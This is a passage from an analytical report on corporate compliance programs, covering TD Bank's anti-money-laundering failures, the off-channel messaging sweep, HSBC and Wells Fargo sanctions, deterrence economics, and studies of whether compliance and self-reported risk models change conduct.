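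Employees, consultants and the OCC had told TD about the weaknesses. AML staff proposed screening domestic ACH transfers in 2012, and an executive rejected the idea. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and again in 2020. Three outside consultants reported problems with the monitoring system between 2018 and 2021. The OCC told TD in 2015 to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing scenarios to do this, but it never put them into use.

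TD's internal audit found in 2018 that the system was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 it found that many reviews of existing scenarios had been outstanding since 2017. It also found that TD had no procedure for adding new scenarios, a weakness the OCC had identified seven years earlier. All the 2020 findings were still open a year later. FinCEN nonetheless concluded that TD's independent testing as a whole had failed to identify material gaps.

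The directors received the audit findings, and the US parent company's board heard that understaffing was a cause of the bank's backlogs, but FinCEN found no evidence that staff told the directors about the gap in check monitoring. In 2023, while preparing a new monitoring system, TD found out how much the old one was missing. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on these gaps, but TD did not add temporary controls or tell its regulators until one of them learned of the problem.

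Between 2018 and 2021, Da Ying Sze and his associates laundered about $474 million through TD branches, often by depositing large amounts of cash and leaving with official bank checks. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. An automated monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses might have flagged some of this, but TD had switched it off in 2011, supposedly for a short time. Branch staff noticed the problem themselves. In August 2020, one store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Only the officer in charge of the US program received reports showing the network's check purchases as extreme outliers. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

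She also had little authority, a problem SEC examiners described at advisers. The head of AML technology, who ran the monitoring system, reported to the group's head of AML, not to her, and she regarded technology as outside her supervision. She needed the group AML head's approval for her budget and every hire. But FinCEN found no evidence that she ever raised the reporting structure with the boards, and it says she had staff remove recommendations for tighter controls from a briefing to senior management.

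Regulators had penalized TD, HSBC and Wells Fargo before each bank's largest case. In September 2013 TD paid $37.5 million to the OCC and FinCEN for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. FinCEN's director said that a poorly resourced and poorly trained staff was unacceptable, but TD later kept its AML budgets flat.

The 2024 sanctions against TD Bank totaled $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), about 80 times the earlier penalty. The Justice Department's share was more than $1.8 billion (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*). FinCEN assessed $1.3 billion, its largest penalty against a bank. The Federal Reserve imposed $123.5 million (Mondaq, *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations*). The OCC (2024) imposed $450 million and restricted the bank's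 growth. These amounts add up to more than $3.1 billion because the agencies credited some of the payments TD made to other agencies.

TD's program failed mainly because it had too few resources, and the outdated scenarios and the officer's weak authority made it worse. It is harder to say whether the text or the execution was at fault. The policies read well, and the backlogs of unreviewed alerts were a failure to carry them out. But excluding checks and ACH transfers was a design decision, and TD had made it in the settings of a computer system, where someone reading the manual would not find it. For several years, TD's annual assessments wrongly listed ACH payments as covered because nobody had tested which transactions the software screened. Whether the fault lay in design or execution would matter under FinCEN's 2026 proposal, since a bank that has not properly established a program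 would get no protection from enforcement.

### Off-channel messages

US brokers must keep copies of their business communications so that examiners and investigators can read them. A firm can archive messages sent through its own systems, but it usually can't see a text or WhatsApp message on an employee's personal phone. Nearly every large firm therefore had a written ban on using personal phones and unapproved apps for business. Employees widely ignored the ban, including many of the managers responsible for enforcing it.

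In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) reports that in September 2022 the SEC fined 15 brokers and an affiliated adviser $1.1 billion, and the CFTC fined 11 institutions $710 million. According to the SEC, these firms had failed to keep the substantial majority of their staff's off-channel messages. Compliance Week's *Latest off-channel comms sweep nets SEC, CFTC $477M in fines* reports that in a further round in August 2024 the agencies again found senior managers among the offenders.

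The SEC's enforcement chief said that by November 2024 the agency had charged more than 100 firms, all of which had admitted breaking the recordkeeping rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Enforcement Chief Doubles Down on Need for Texting Crackdown* (2024). The SEC now counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the combined total for the SEC and CFTC at nearly $3.6 billion.

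Nobody followed the policy in these cases, and the fault was almost entirely in execution. The ban on texting was clear, and obeying it was only somewhat inconvenient. A manager who texted her own team about a deal knew she was breaking the rule, and her team learned from her that it did not matter. The design may also be partly to blame, because staff will probably break a ban on texting if clients prefer to text and the firm offers no approved app. But even a better rule would have depended on the managers who were breaking the existing one.

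The SEC's view of these cases has changed since 2025. In the last round, in January 2025, 12 firms paid a combined $63 million, and White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* correctly suggested that the change of administration might end the sweep. Some firms in that round got easier terms. One could conduct an internal audit, whereas earlier firms had to hire an outside consultant for two years. Several earlier firms asked for the same treatment. The SEC refused in April 2025, and Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025) quotes its remark that "settlor's remorse" was no reason to reopen a settlement. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she thought the earlier firms were being treated unfairly, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting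 Settlements* (2025). The SEC turned down a second set of requests in June.

In its April 2026 annual enforcement report, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC called its own off-channel cases a misallocation of resources that reflected "a bias for volume of cases", and said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors. The SEC (2026) obtained $343 million in civil penalties for violations of every kind in fiscal 2026, compared with the more than $600 million it imposed for recordkeeping violations alone in fiscal 2024.

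One weakness in the argument about harm is that investigators use these records to discover harm. When messages are missing, they may be unable to say whether anyone suffered. The SEC said in January 2025 that the missing messages had impeded its investigations. Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, objects in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* (November 2026) that the agency has for decades enforced rules meant to prevent harm as well as rules against fraud. The critics of the sweep have a stronger argument about proportion, because tens of millions of dollars is a large penalty for texting when nobody has shown that the texts hid anything.

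Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, an opinion article, argues that the sweep led firms to work harder at keeping records. If so, firms changed their behavior because of the penalties, since the written bans were already in place. The duty to keep records remains in force, although the SEC's 2026 agenda includes possible changes to it.

### The programs that leave no case

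All of this evidence comes from failures. Agencies don't issue orders when an adviser's program stops an employee from trading ahead of clients, so someone who read only enforcement files would conclude that compliance programs never work. This is a valid objection to using the cases to estimate how often programs fail, since no number of cases like TD's can show what share of banks have a sound AML program.

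Failures that nobody discovers also produce no cases, which biases the sample in the other direction. TD's monitoring gap lasted more than a decade before a regulator understood its size. The number of cases also depends on what an agency chooses to pursue. In fiscal 2025 the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions and closed 1,095 investigations of possible violations without bringing a case. Some of the firms in those investigations may have had good programs, and others may have had bad ones that the SEC decided not to pursue.

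Some of the evidence is less affected by this problem. The 2020 alert draws on examinations, which cover a wider group of firms than the enforcement files, although examiners tend to select risky firms and the alert lists only what they found wrong. The off-channel sweep covered more than 100 firms, including some of the largest on Wall Street. The SEC chose which firms to investigate, but so many made admissions that it is hard to argue they were a careless minority.

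The case files also contain a few comparisons with programs that worked better. One of Knight's own trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their limits. Sze tried to launder money through numerous institutions and told investigators that he took most of it to TD because its policies were by far the most permissive. In early 2021, TD accepted a group of New York companies that claimed to deal in precious metals and soon began depositing large amounts of cash. Another bank had closed the same companies' accounts less than a month after opening them, but TD kept them as customers for about a year.

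## Penalties, monitors and repeat violations

A bank that underfunds its compliance program saves money every year and pays a penalty only if someone finds out. TD Bank paid $3.1 billion in penalties, long after it began saving money this way.

### When a program pays for itself

Suppose that neglecting its program saves a firm an amount C. Regulators have a chance p of discovering the neglect and punishing it, and the penalty would be F. If the firm cares only about money, the program pays for itself when

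p × F > C.

A compliance program is worth its cost only when the chance of punishment for neglecting it exceeds the savings from neglect divided by the penalty. If neglect saves $10 million and the penalty would be $100 million, that chance must exceed 10 percent. Some AI statutes cap the penalty, which also limits the savings that the threat of a fine can outweigh.

HSBC's case supplies real figures for most of this calculation. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank reports that HSBC's US subsidiary spent $244 million on its AML program in 2011, about nine times what it spent in 2009. That puts the 2009 figure at roughly $27 million. HSBC's 2012 settlement cost it $1.256 billion in forfeiture, and *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks at HSBC Press Conference* reports another $665 million in civil penalties, so F is about $1.92 billion.

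Estimating C, the amount HSBC saved, requires assuming that an adequate program would have cost $244 million a year from 2006 through 2009 and that HSBC spent $27 million in each of those years. The saving is then $217 million a year, or $868 million in total, and the break-even chance of detection is 45 percent. But the $244 million figure is the 2011 budget, which probably included the cost of catching up. If an adequate program would have cost half as much, the saving falls to about $380 million and the break-even chance to 20 percent.

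Even the lower figure is hard to meet for a violation that can go unnoticed for years. The calculation leaves out the profit from customers whom a better program would have turned away, which adds to the bank's incentive to neglect compliance. The cost of repairs and the damage to the bank's reputation, also left out, reduce that incentive. The calculation also treats the bank as a single decision-maker, although an executive who meets a budget target this year may have left before shareholders pay the fine.

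### What each sanction changes

Regulators and prosecutors can do more than raise F. Their main sanctions work in different ways, and TD's 2024 settlements combined several of them.

| Sanction | What it changes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The cost of the past violation | Shareholders pay, often years after managers made the savings |
| Ordered correction | Which repairs the firm must make | The firm can work slowly if delay costs it nothing |
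| Outside monitor | How much the authorities know about the repairs | The term may end before the repairs do |
| Growth limit | The cost of each further month of delay | A firm with no plans to grow loses little |
| Criminal plea | The firm's legal status, including its eligibility for some licenses and contracts | Prosecutors may fear the effect on customers and employees |
| Individual ban | An executive's career | In a large firm, it is hard to prove who was responsible |

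### HSBC: orders, a settlement and a monitor

HSBC's US bank had promised to improve its AML program well before the conduct that led to the 2012 settlement. From 2003 to 2006 it operated under a written agreement with its regulators that required better customer checks and monitoring of transfers. According to the facts HSBC admitted to the Department of Justice, it had fewer AML employees by 2007 than its own plans required, and senior executives then froze staffing to raise the return on shareholders' money. In 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts about suspicious wires each month, or more than 150 per person every working day.

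The bank also rated Mexico in its lowest risk category until 2009, so its software generally did not review wires from there. As a result, more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate went unmonitored. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the US bank.

In October 2010 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to correct its program. The OCC (2010) left open whether it would also impose a penalty. The OCC (2012) later fined the bank $500 million, partly because it had not fully complied with the 2010 order.

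The fine was part of a December 2012 settlement that included a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them, then drop them if the company meets its terms. HSBC agreed to a five-year term and an outside monitor. By then it had raised its US AML staff from 92 full-time employees to about 880, replaced most of its top managers and taken back bonuses from some senior compliance officers.

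The monitor, former prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, found that money and new managers had not fixed the bank's compliance problems. In a summary reported in ICIJ's *More regulatory issues likely, HSBC exec reportedly admits* (2015), he called progress "too slow" in some instances and named the bank's culture and compliance technology as two of the biggest barriers. He also found that senior managers in a US investment banking unit had obstructed an internal review in 2014, which made the final audit report more favorable to them, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC monitor cites management resistance amidst progress*.

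A year later Cherkasky reported "commendable progress" but still could not certify that the bank's program would detect violations, according to American Banker's *HSBC Hasn't Adhered to Terms of U.S. Prosecution Agreement*. Business Recorder's *HSBC comes up short in money laundering vigilance* reports that HSBC spent more than $680 million on oversight in 2015 alone. Prosecutors let the agreement expire in December 2017 and dropped the charges.

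In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC's main UK bank £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its transaction monitoring from March 2010 to March 2018. Among other failings, the bank had not properly tested the settings that determined which payments its software flagged, or checked that the data entering the system was complete. Most of the monitor's term fell within those eight years. The case shows that a group can spend heavily while under a monitor and still leave similar faults elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the repaired US program failed again, because it concerned a different legal entity and UK law, and the FCA stated that its findings were not part of the 2012 US action.

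### Wells Fargo: a limit on growth

In 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not requested. After more scandals, the Federal Reserve prohibited the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management and an outside party reviewed the work. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

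The limit lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on June 3, 2025, after completing its own review of the repairs. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it after the bank had shown that the improvements were effective and completed a second outside review. Wells Fargo then had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

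HSBC's fine was a fixed sum, so once the bank had paid it, further delay in fixing its compliance program brought no added penalty unless prosecutors extended their agreement with the bank or revived the charges. Wells Fargo, by contrast, lost business under the Federal Reserve's asset cap for as long as its repairs were incomplete, and it could not pay to have the cap removed. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the bank's shares surged when the cap ended, which suggests that investors thought it was costly.

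Even so, the repairs were slow. Two 2011 orders without a growth limit, both about the bank's mortgage business, remained in force for fourteen years, until February 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), compared with eight years for the 2018 order. The growth limit may have sped up repairs, but so may the new chief executive hired in 2019, who cleared most of the orders at around the same time. One bank's history isn't enough to separate the two causes.

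A growth limit can also hurt people outside the bank. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed its limit on Wells Fargo so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. A regulator considering such a limit has to ask who would go without the service, and whether it would keep the limit in place during an emergency.

### Repeat offenders, and whether monitors work

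No agency publishes a regular count of repeat violations by large financial firms. The nearest thing is a 2011 analysis by Edward Wyatt of The New York Times, who found at least 51 cases since 1996 in which Wall Street firms had broken antifraud laws they had promised the SEC not to break. The cases involved 19 firms. For companies of all kinds, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in 2022 that between 10 and 20 percent of large corporate criminal settlements involved repeat offenders.

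The rate is much lower in federal sentencing records. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a thirty-year review by the US Sentencing Commission (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), reports that courts increased the penalty score of only 54 organizations, or 2.4 percent, because of similar earlier misconduct. This figure is weak evidence about big banks, because some 70 percent of the organizations in the review had fewer than 50 employees. The review also leaves out banks whose charges prosecutors deferred and then dropped, including HSBC in its 2012 case, because those banks were never sentenced.

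The higher figures also need careful interpretation, because a bank with 200,000 employees and thousands of legal duties will probably break some rule twice even if its program is sound. A second violation of the same kind, after a warning, is stronger evidence that the first penalty failed. HSBC's US bank repeated a violation in this way between 2006 and 2012, and TD has also done so.

There is even less evidence on the effect of monitors. HSBC's monitor discovered that managers had interfered with an audit, which would not have been apparent from the bank's ordinary reports. But nobody can say how HSBC would have behaved without a monitor, and comparisons with unmonitored firms are unreliable because prosecutors impose monitors on the firms they trust least. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Justice Department develop ways to measure whether deferred prosecution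 agreements, which often include monitors, were achieving their purpose.

Secrecy makes the question harder to study. HSBC's monitor wrote a report of about 1,000 pages, but the public saw only prosecutors' summaries. Hubert Dean Moore, a customer in a mortgage dispute with HSBC, asked the court to release the report, and a trial judge agreed to publish a redacted version. HSBC and the government appealed. The Second Circuit reversed the decision in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), holding that the report was not a judicial document because the judge had no real role in supervising the agreement.

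The government has a reasonable case for keeping monitors' reports confidential. A full report could show criminals where the controls are weak, and secrecy encourages candor, as it does in bank examinations. But a monitor could publish the number of overdue repairs without revealing how the software works. Investors and other regulators now depend on summaries written by the prosecutors who negotiated the settlement.

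### Credit for a good program

A program is worth more to a firm if it reduces the penalty for violations that happen anyway. Federal sentencing guidelines have included such a reduction since 1991. Each convicted organization starts with a culpability score of 5. Aggravating factors such as obstruction raise the score, and an effective compliance program lowers it by 3. The score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers that a judge applies to a base fine. At a score of 5, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so a base fine of $10 million produces a range of $10 million to $20 million. At a score of 2, they are 0.4 and 0.8, and the range falls to $4 million to $8 million.

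Hardly any organizations receive this credit. Grilli and colleagues report that courts sentenced 4,946 organizations from fiscal 1992 through 2021, and 11 of them earned the reduction. Only the 2,421 organizations to which courts applied the fine guidelines could have benefited, but even among those the share is about half of one percent. Six of the 11 had fewer than 50 employees. The Commission could not describe how their programs met the standard, because the court files did not include that information. Almost 90 percent of sentenced organizations had no program.

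The Commission's count understates the credit firms receive for their compliance programs, because most of it comes before sentencing. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's program when they decide whether to bring charges. A company with a good program may avoid charges or get a deferred prosecution agreement, and the Commission's figures include neither outcome. But nobody knows how many of these decisions depended on the program. In HSBC's deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors gave the bank credit for repairs it made after investigators arrived, which rewards cooperation more than foresight.

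The SEC set out its own approach in the 2001 Seaboard report. The agency considers whether a company policed itself before the violation, reported it, repaired the damage and cooperated, but it assigns no numerical weight to these factors. In 2024 it charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners in a sweep over off-channel messages. Other firms in the sweep paid millions, but the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem.

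### The shift in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division changed its policy on monitors to limit their costs and require regular meetings between the monitor, the company and prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). The limits address a real complaint, because the company pays the monitor and has little control over how far the work expands. But a tight budget may keep a monitor from looking beyond the known problem.

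On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases except antitrust. If a company voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates and promptly fixes the problem, prosecutors will decline to charge it unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as repeat offending. Except in particularly egregious cases, a company that narrowly misses those conditions can still expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, a 50 to 75 percent cut in its penalty and no monitor, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*.

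In the deterrence formula, halving F doubles the break-even chance of detection. A firm that expects leniency even if it is caught therefore has less reason to spend on prevention. But a firm must come forward to get the full benefit, and it can report only the violations it has found. If the policy persuades firms to look for violations and report them, p will rise, which may make up for the smaller penalty. How often that happens will depend on whether firms believe investigators would have found the violations anyway.

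The first company to benefit was Balt SAS, a French medical device maker. According to *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors declined to charge it over alleged foreign bribery and announced an indictment of two individuals the same day.

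## Whether compliance programs changed conduct

Regulators punish weak programs and reduce penalties for good ones because they believe programs prevent violations. The SEC gave no figures to support this belief when it wrote the adviser rule in 2003. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect of programs, but few have separated it from the effects of other changes at a firm.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

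Suppose an adviser's employees commit 30 violations in a year, and the firm catches and records three. The firm then hires a compliance team, which deters some employees and catches more of the others. The next year, employees commit 20 violations and the firm records 12. Recorded violations have quadrupled even though misconduct has fallen by a third.

A good compliance program should increase the detection of violations. *Reframing Compliance* (Baer, 2025) describes compliance as joining a firm's internal monitoring to the government's enforcement powers, so that the government can detect and punish more violations. A researcher who counts recorded violations may therefore mistake better detection for worse conduct, and a firm can improve its record by no longer looking for violations.

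Researchers also lack suitable firms to compare. Rule 206(4)-7 took effect for all SEC-registered advisers in 2004. If advisers behaved better afterwards, the cause could have been the rule or the mutual fund prosecutions of the previous year. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs similar advisers who knew about the prosecutions but did not have to follow the rule. The main group outside the rule, small advisers registered with the states, had different clients and regulators. Comparing firms that chose to build strong programs with firms that didn't is no better, since managers who spend freely on compliance were probably more careful already.

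The most informative studies use legal changes that affected some firms and left similar ones alone.

### Hedge funds that had to register

Hedge funds provide the nearest thing to a test of Rule 206(4)-7. Many of their managers were exempt from SEC registration, and therefore from the rule, until the SEC closed the exemption in December 2004. A federal appeals court struck down that change in June 2006, and some managers withdrew their registrations. In 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC again made most of them register.

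*Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg 2019) compared funds whose registration status changed with funds that stayed registered throughout. Registration brought a compliance program, SEC examinations and a public form disclosing the manager's conflicts of interest, disciplinary history and auditor.

Nobody can observe false reporting directly, so Honigsberg looked for two suspicious patterns in the monthly returns that funds report and counted each as one flag. One is a shortage of small losses compared with small gains, which suggests that managers are reporting small losses as gains. (Bernard Madoff reported losses in only 16 of 215 months.) The other is unusually high returns in December, which suggests that a manager held back gains earlier in the year.

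After the 2011 change, the average number of flags per fund fell from 0.39 to 0.13 at newly registered funds and rose from 0.32 to 0.36 at funds that were already registered. Across the 2004 and 2011 changes, mandatory registration reduced the average by roughly 0.21 to 0.35 flags, after adjusting for other differences between funds. *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2013) studied the first two changes and also found that misreporting fell at funds that had to register, then rose again at those that deregistered after the court's decision. Honigsberg found a similar rise, but it was no longer clear when she compared those funds with closely matched ones.

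These results are weaker evidence for compliance programs than they appear, because flags also fell at funds whose managers Dodd-Frank regulated more lightly. Managers of private funds with less than $150 million in US assets had to file disclosures but did not need a compliance program or face routine examinations. Flags at their funds fell from 0.46 to 0.12, a drop statistically indistinguishable from the one at fully regulated funds.

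Honigsberg argues that misreporting fell because disclosure embarrassed managers into better habits. Once they had to say publicly whether they had an auditor and who it was, many hired one or changed to a better-known one. About 17 or 18 percent of the newly registered funds that already had auditors switched, nearly always to a Big Four firm, while none of the comparison funds did. Misreporting generally fell most at funds that hired or changed auditors. Managers also told Honigsberg that their chief compliance officers had gained status after registration, but she had no data to test whether that mattered.

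The program requirement may therefore have had little effect beyond that of disclosure. But the closest comparison, between US managers just below and just above the $150 million threshold, covers only 49 funds. Its margin of error is larger than the full estimated effect of registration, so the study could have missed a considerable benefit from compliance programs and examinations.

### Brokers that had to vouch for their controls

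A 2014 change to the SEC's reporting rule for brokers provides a cleaner test of internal controls. Brokers that hold customers' money and securities must have enough capital and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The change also requires their managers to state that the firm's controls give reasonable assurance of preventing or promptly detecting breaches of these rules. Only about 5 percent of brokers hold customers' assets. The others pass them on to another firm, so the requirement did not apply to them.

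*RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, followed 3,086 brokers from 2010 to 2017. The affected brokers bought servers and software to track their finances and operations, and their technology budgets rose 24 percent relative to those of unaffected brokers. Their annual chance of receiving a customer complaint fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the unaffected brokers. The average chance across all brokers in the study was 9.9 percent, but the affected brokers were larger and probably drew more complaints to begin with, so their misconduct did not necessarily fall by nearly half.

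Most of these complaints concerned unsuitable recommendations, excessive trading and commissions. They had nothing to do with the new requirement, which the SEC intended to protect assets in custody. The study's explanation is that a broker with modern record systems could cheaply add software to monitor how its employees treated customers. Complaints about fraud, forgery and theft did not fall, although they should have fallen most if closer attention from auditors had caused the improvement. The study still could not rule out some effect from closer scrutiny by auditors or regulators.

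At small brokers, the added technology spending was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints, though this leaves out any benefit to their reputations. *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, from the McCombs School of Business, notes that the study did not examine whether customers' assets became safer. The requirement thus seems to have improved conduct it did not address, but its effect on its main purpose, protecting those assets, is unknown.

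### Misconduct that persists under supervision

FINRA's rules require brokers to supervise every registered employee, yet misconduct remains common. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7 percent of US financial advisers had a disciplinary record for misconduct. At some of the largest firms, the share was more than 15 percent. About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders. In a presentation of the study, Egan and colleagues put the median damages at $40,000, which suggests that most of the misconduct was not trivial.

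An earlier version of *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* reports that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs afterwards. Other firms hire 44 percent of those advisers within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

Nobody knows what the 7 percent figure would be without supervision, so it does not show that supervision fails. The records also exist partly because firms must report complaints and regulators publish them. The differences between firms are more informative, because some had persistent misconduct and others had clean records under the same supervision rule. A mandate can require a firm to check a job applicant's history, but a firm willing to hire people its competitors have dismissed can still do so after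 the check.

### When a bank measures its own risk

Banks' risk models allow a sharper test of self-written controls because researchers can compare what a bank predicted with what happened. Banks must fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The international Basel II standards let a large bank use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are, once its supervisor has approved them. Riskier loans require more capital, which banks consider expensive, so a low estimate saves the bank money. An AI developer has a similar incentive to underestimate risk if it designs the test that determines whether its model needs costly safeguards.

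Germany introduced the new approach in 2007, and banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For a while, two banks could estimate the same company's chance of default when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such pairs in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital. An estimate of 1 percent, for example, would typically fall to between 0.71 and 0.78 percent.

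The banks seem to have known that the model-based loans were riskier than they had estimated, because they charged interest rates on them at least as high as on the other loans. If supervisors had used actual default rates, required capital for the model-based loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76 percent. Banks short of capital underestimated risk the most, and capital requirements matched losses least well under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion. Behn and colleagues did not find that banks cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new approach. The problem was greater for loans made after the reform, so it may have come from how banks built and used their models rather than from anyone altering an estimate.

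Banks' reports of their trading risk can be checked against their actual losses. A bank might report that it expects to lose no more than $50 million on 99 trading days out of 100. If its model is accurate, losses will exceed that limit on about one trading day in 100, however risky its trading is, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher limit. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected such figures from 16 large banks for 2002 to 2013. On average, losses exceeded the reported limit 0.54 times a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change in the data), its losses exceeded the limit 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

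The reported limit determines how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Regulators raise the requirement if losses exceed the limit five or more times in a year, but a bank that understates its risk can hold less capital immediately and faces the higher requirement later, if at all. If the market stays calm, nobody notices. If the requirement does rise, the bank may by then find it easier to raise money. The bank therefore has the most reason to understate its risk when it is short of capital, which is also when its supervisor most needs an accurate figure.

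The excess losses were heavily concentrated in 2007 to 2009, so some banks may simply have had models that performed badly in the financial crisis. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the penalty threshold. Banks that had just crossed it already bore much of the burden of closer scrutiny, so they had less to lose from further excess losses. In the following quarter, these banks had almost five times as many excess losses as banks just below the threshold. But a bad model would also produce excess losses quarter after quarter, so this test is convincing only if the banks just above the threshold did not have markedly worse models than those just below it.

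Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found the same tendency in the United States. When several banks share a large corporate loan, each separately estimates the chance that the borrower will default, and regulators collect the estimates. Among 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, those with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. Estimates from banks with low and high capital differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. The rules set no specific penalty for an inaccurate model.

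The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos adjusted for each bank's lasting characteristics, such as its general attitude to risk, which is evidence against the explanation that banks with little capital are just more optimistic than their peers. The pattern was also concentrated among privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know least. Estimates from banks with little capital explained the interest rates on loans less well than other banks' estimates did, which suggests that those banks left some of what they knew out of their reports.

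Banks can lower their loss estimates without breaking any rule. They choose how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use, and prices from a calm period produce lower estimates. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova find that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. An examiner who checks only whether each choice is allowed could approve them all without noticing that nearly all of them lower the estimate.

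### Measuring activity instead of results

In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Why Compliance Programs Fail", Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued that companies often judge their programs by counting activity instead of measuring results. For example, a company may report that 98 percent of its staff completed a course on bribery, but that figure doesn't show whether they learned to recognize a bribe. The company could instead test employees before and after the course, or check whether questionable payments became less common in the offices that took it.

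Compliance activity can grow greatly without clear evidence of results, as it has with the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions send to FinCEN when they suspect a crime. Banks and similar institutions filed roughly 80,000 in 1997. In fiscal 2023, when the duty also covered businesses such as casinos and brokers, the total was about 4.6 million. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their 2017 reports and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent.

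The institute wants lighter reporting duties, and its measure understates how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A report that nobody reads this year may also help to identify a criminal later. Still, banks have a clear incentive to file too many reports. Regulators penalize a bank for missing a suspicious payment, as they did TD Bank, but seldom for reporting a harmless one, so a compliance officer who is unsure will file.

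### Programs for show, and the reply

Some scholars think many compliance programs exist mainly to protect the firm. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. US law nonetheless reduces penalties for firms that have them. Krawiec warned that firms would spend heavily on largely cosmetic programs and that the law would deter misconduct too little. Her companion article, *Organizational Misconduct*, argues that this could last because courts and agencies cannot easily tell an effective program from a cosmetic one, so a firm can get the legal benefit from the cheaper kind.

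The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related process in employment law. Civil rights statutes did not say exactly what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges gradually came to treat these structures, which Edelman called symbolic, as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Examiners could similarly come to accept whatever most firms do as meeting the "reasonably designed" standard.

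William Laufer warned in 1999 that managers may take less care if they expect a compliance program to protect their company from prosecution, just as a fully insured driver may take less care. The company can also blame any violation on an employee who ignored the manual. Todd Haugh argues in *The Criminalization of Compliance* that some programs make employees behave worse. When a firm imitates criminal law in policing its staff, they may come to see its rules as illegitimate and find it easier to excuse breaking them.

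TD Bank's Zelle monitoring and the widely ignored bans on texting fit the view that compliance programs are cosmetic. The sentencing record fits that view less well because courts have hardly ever given companies credit for an effective program, though prosecutors may give it more readily.

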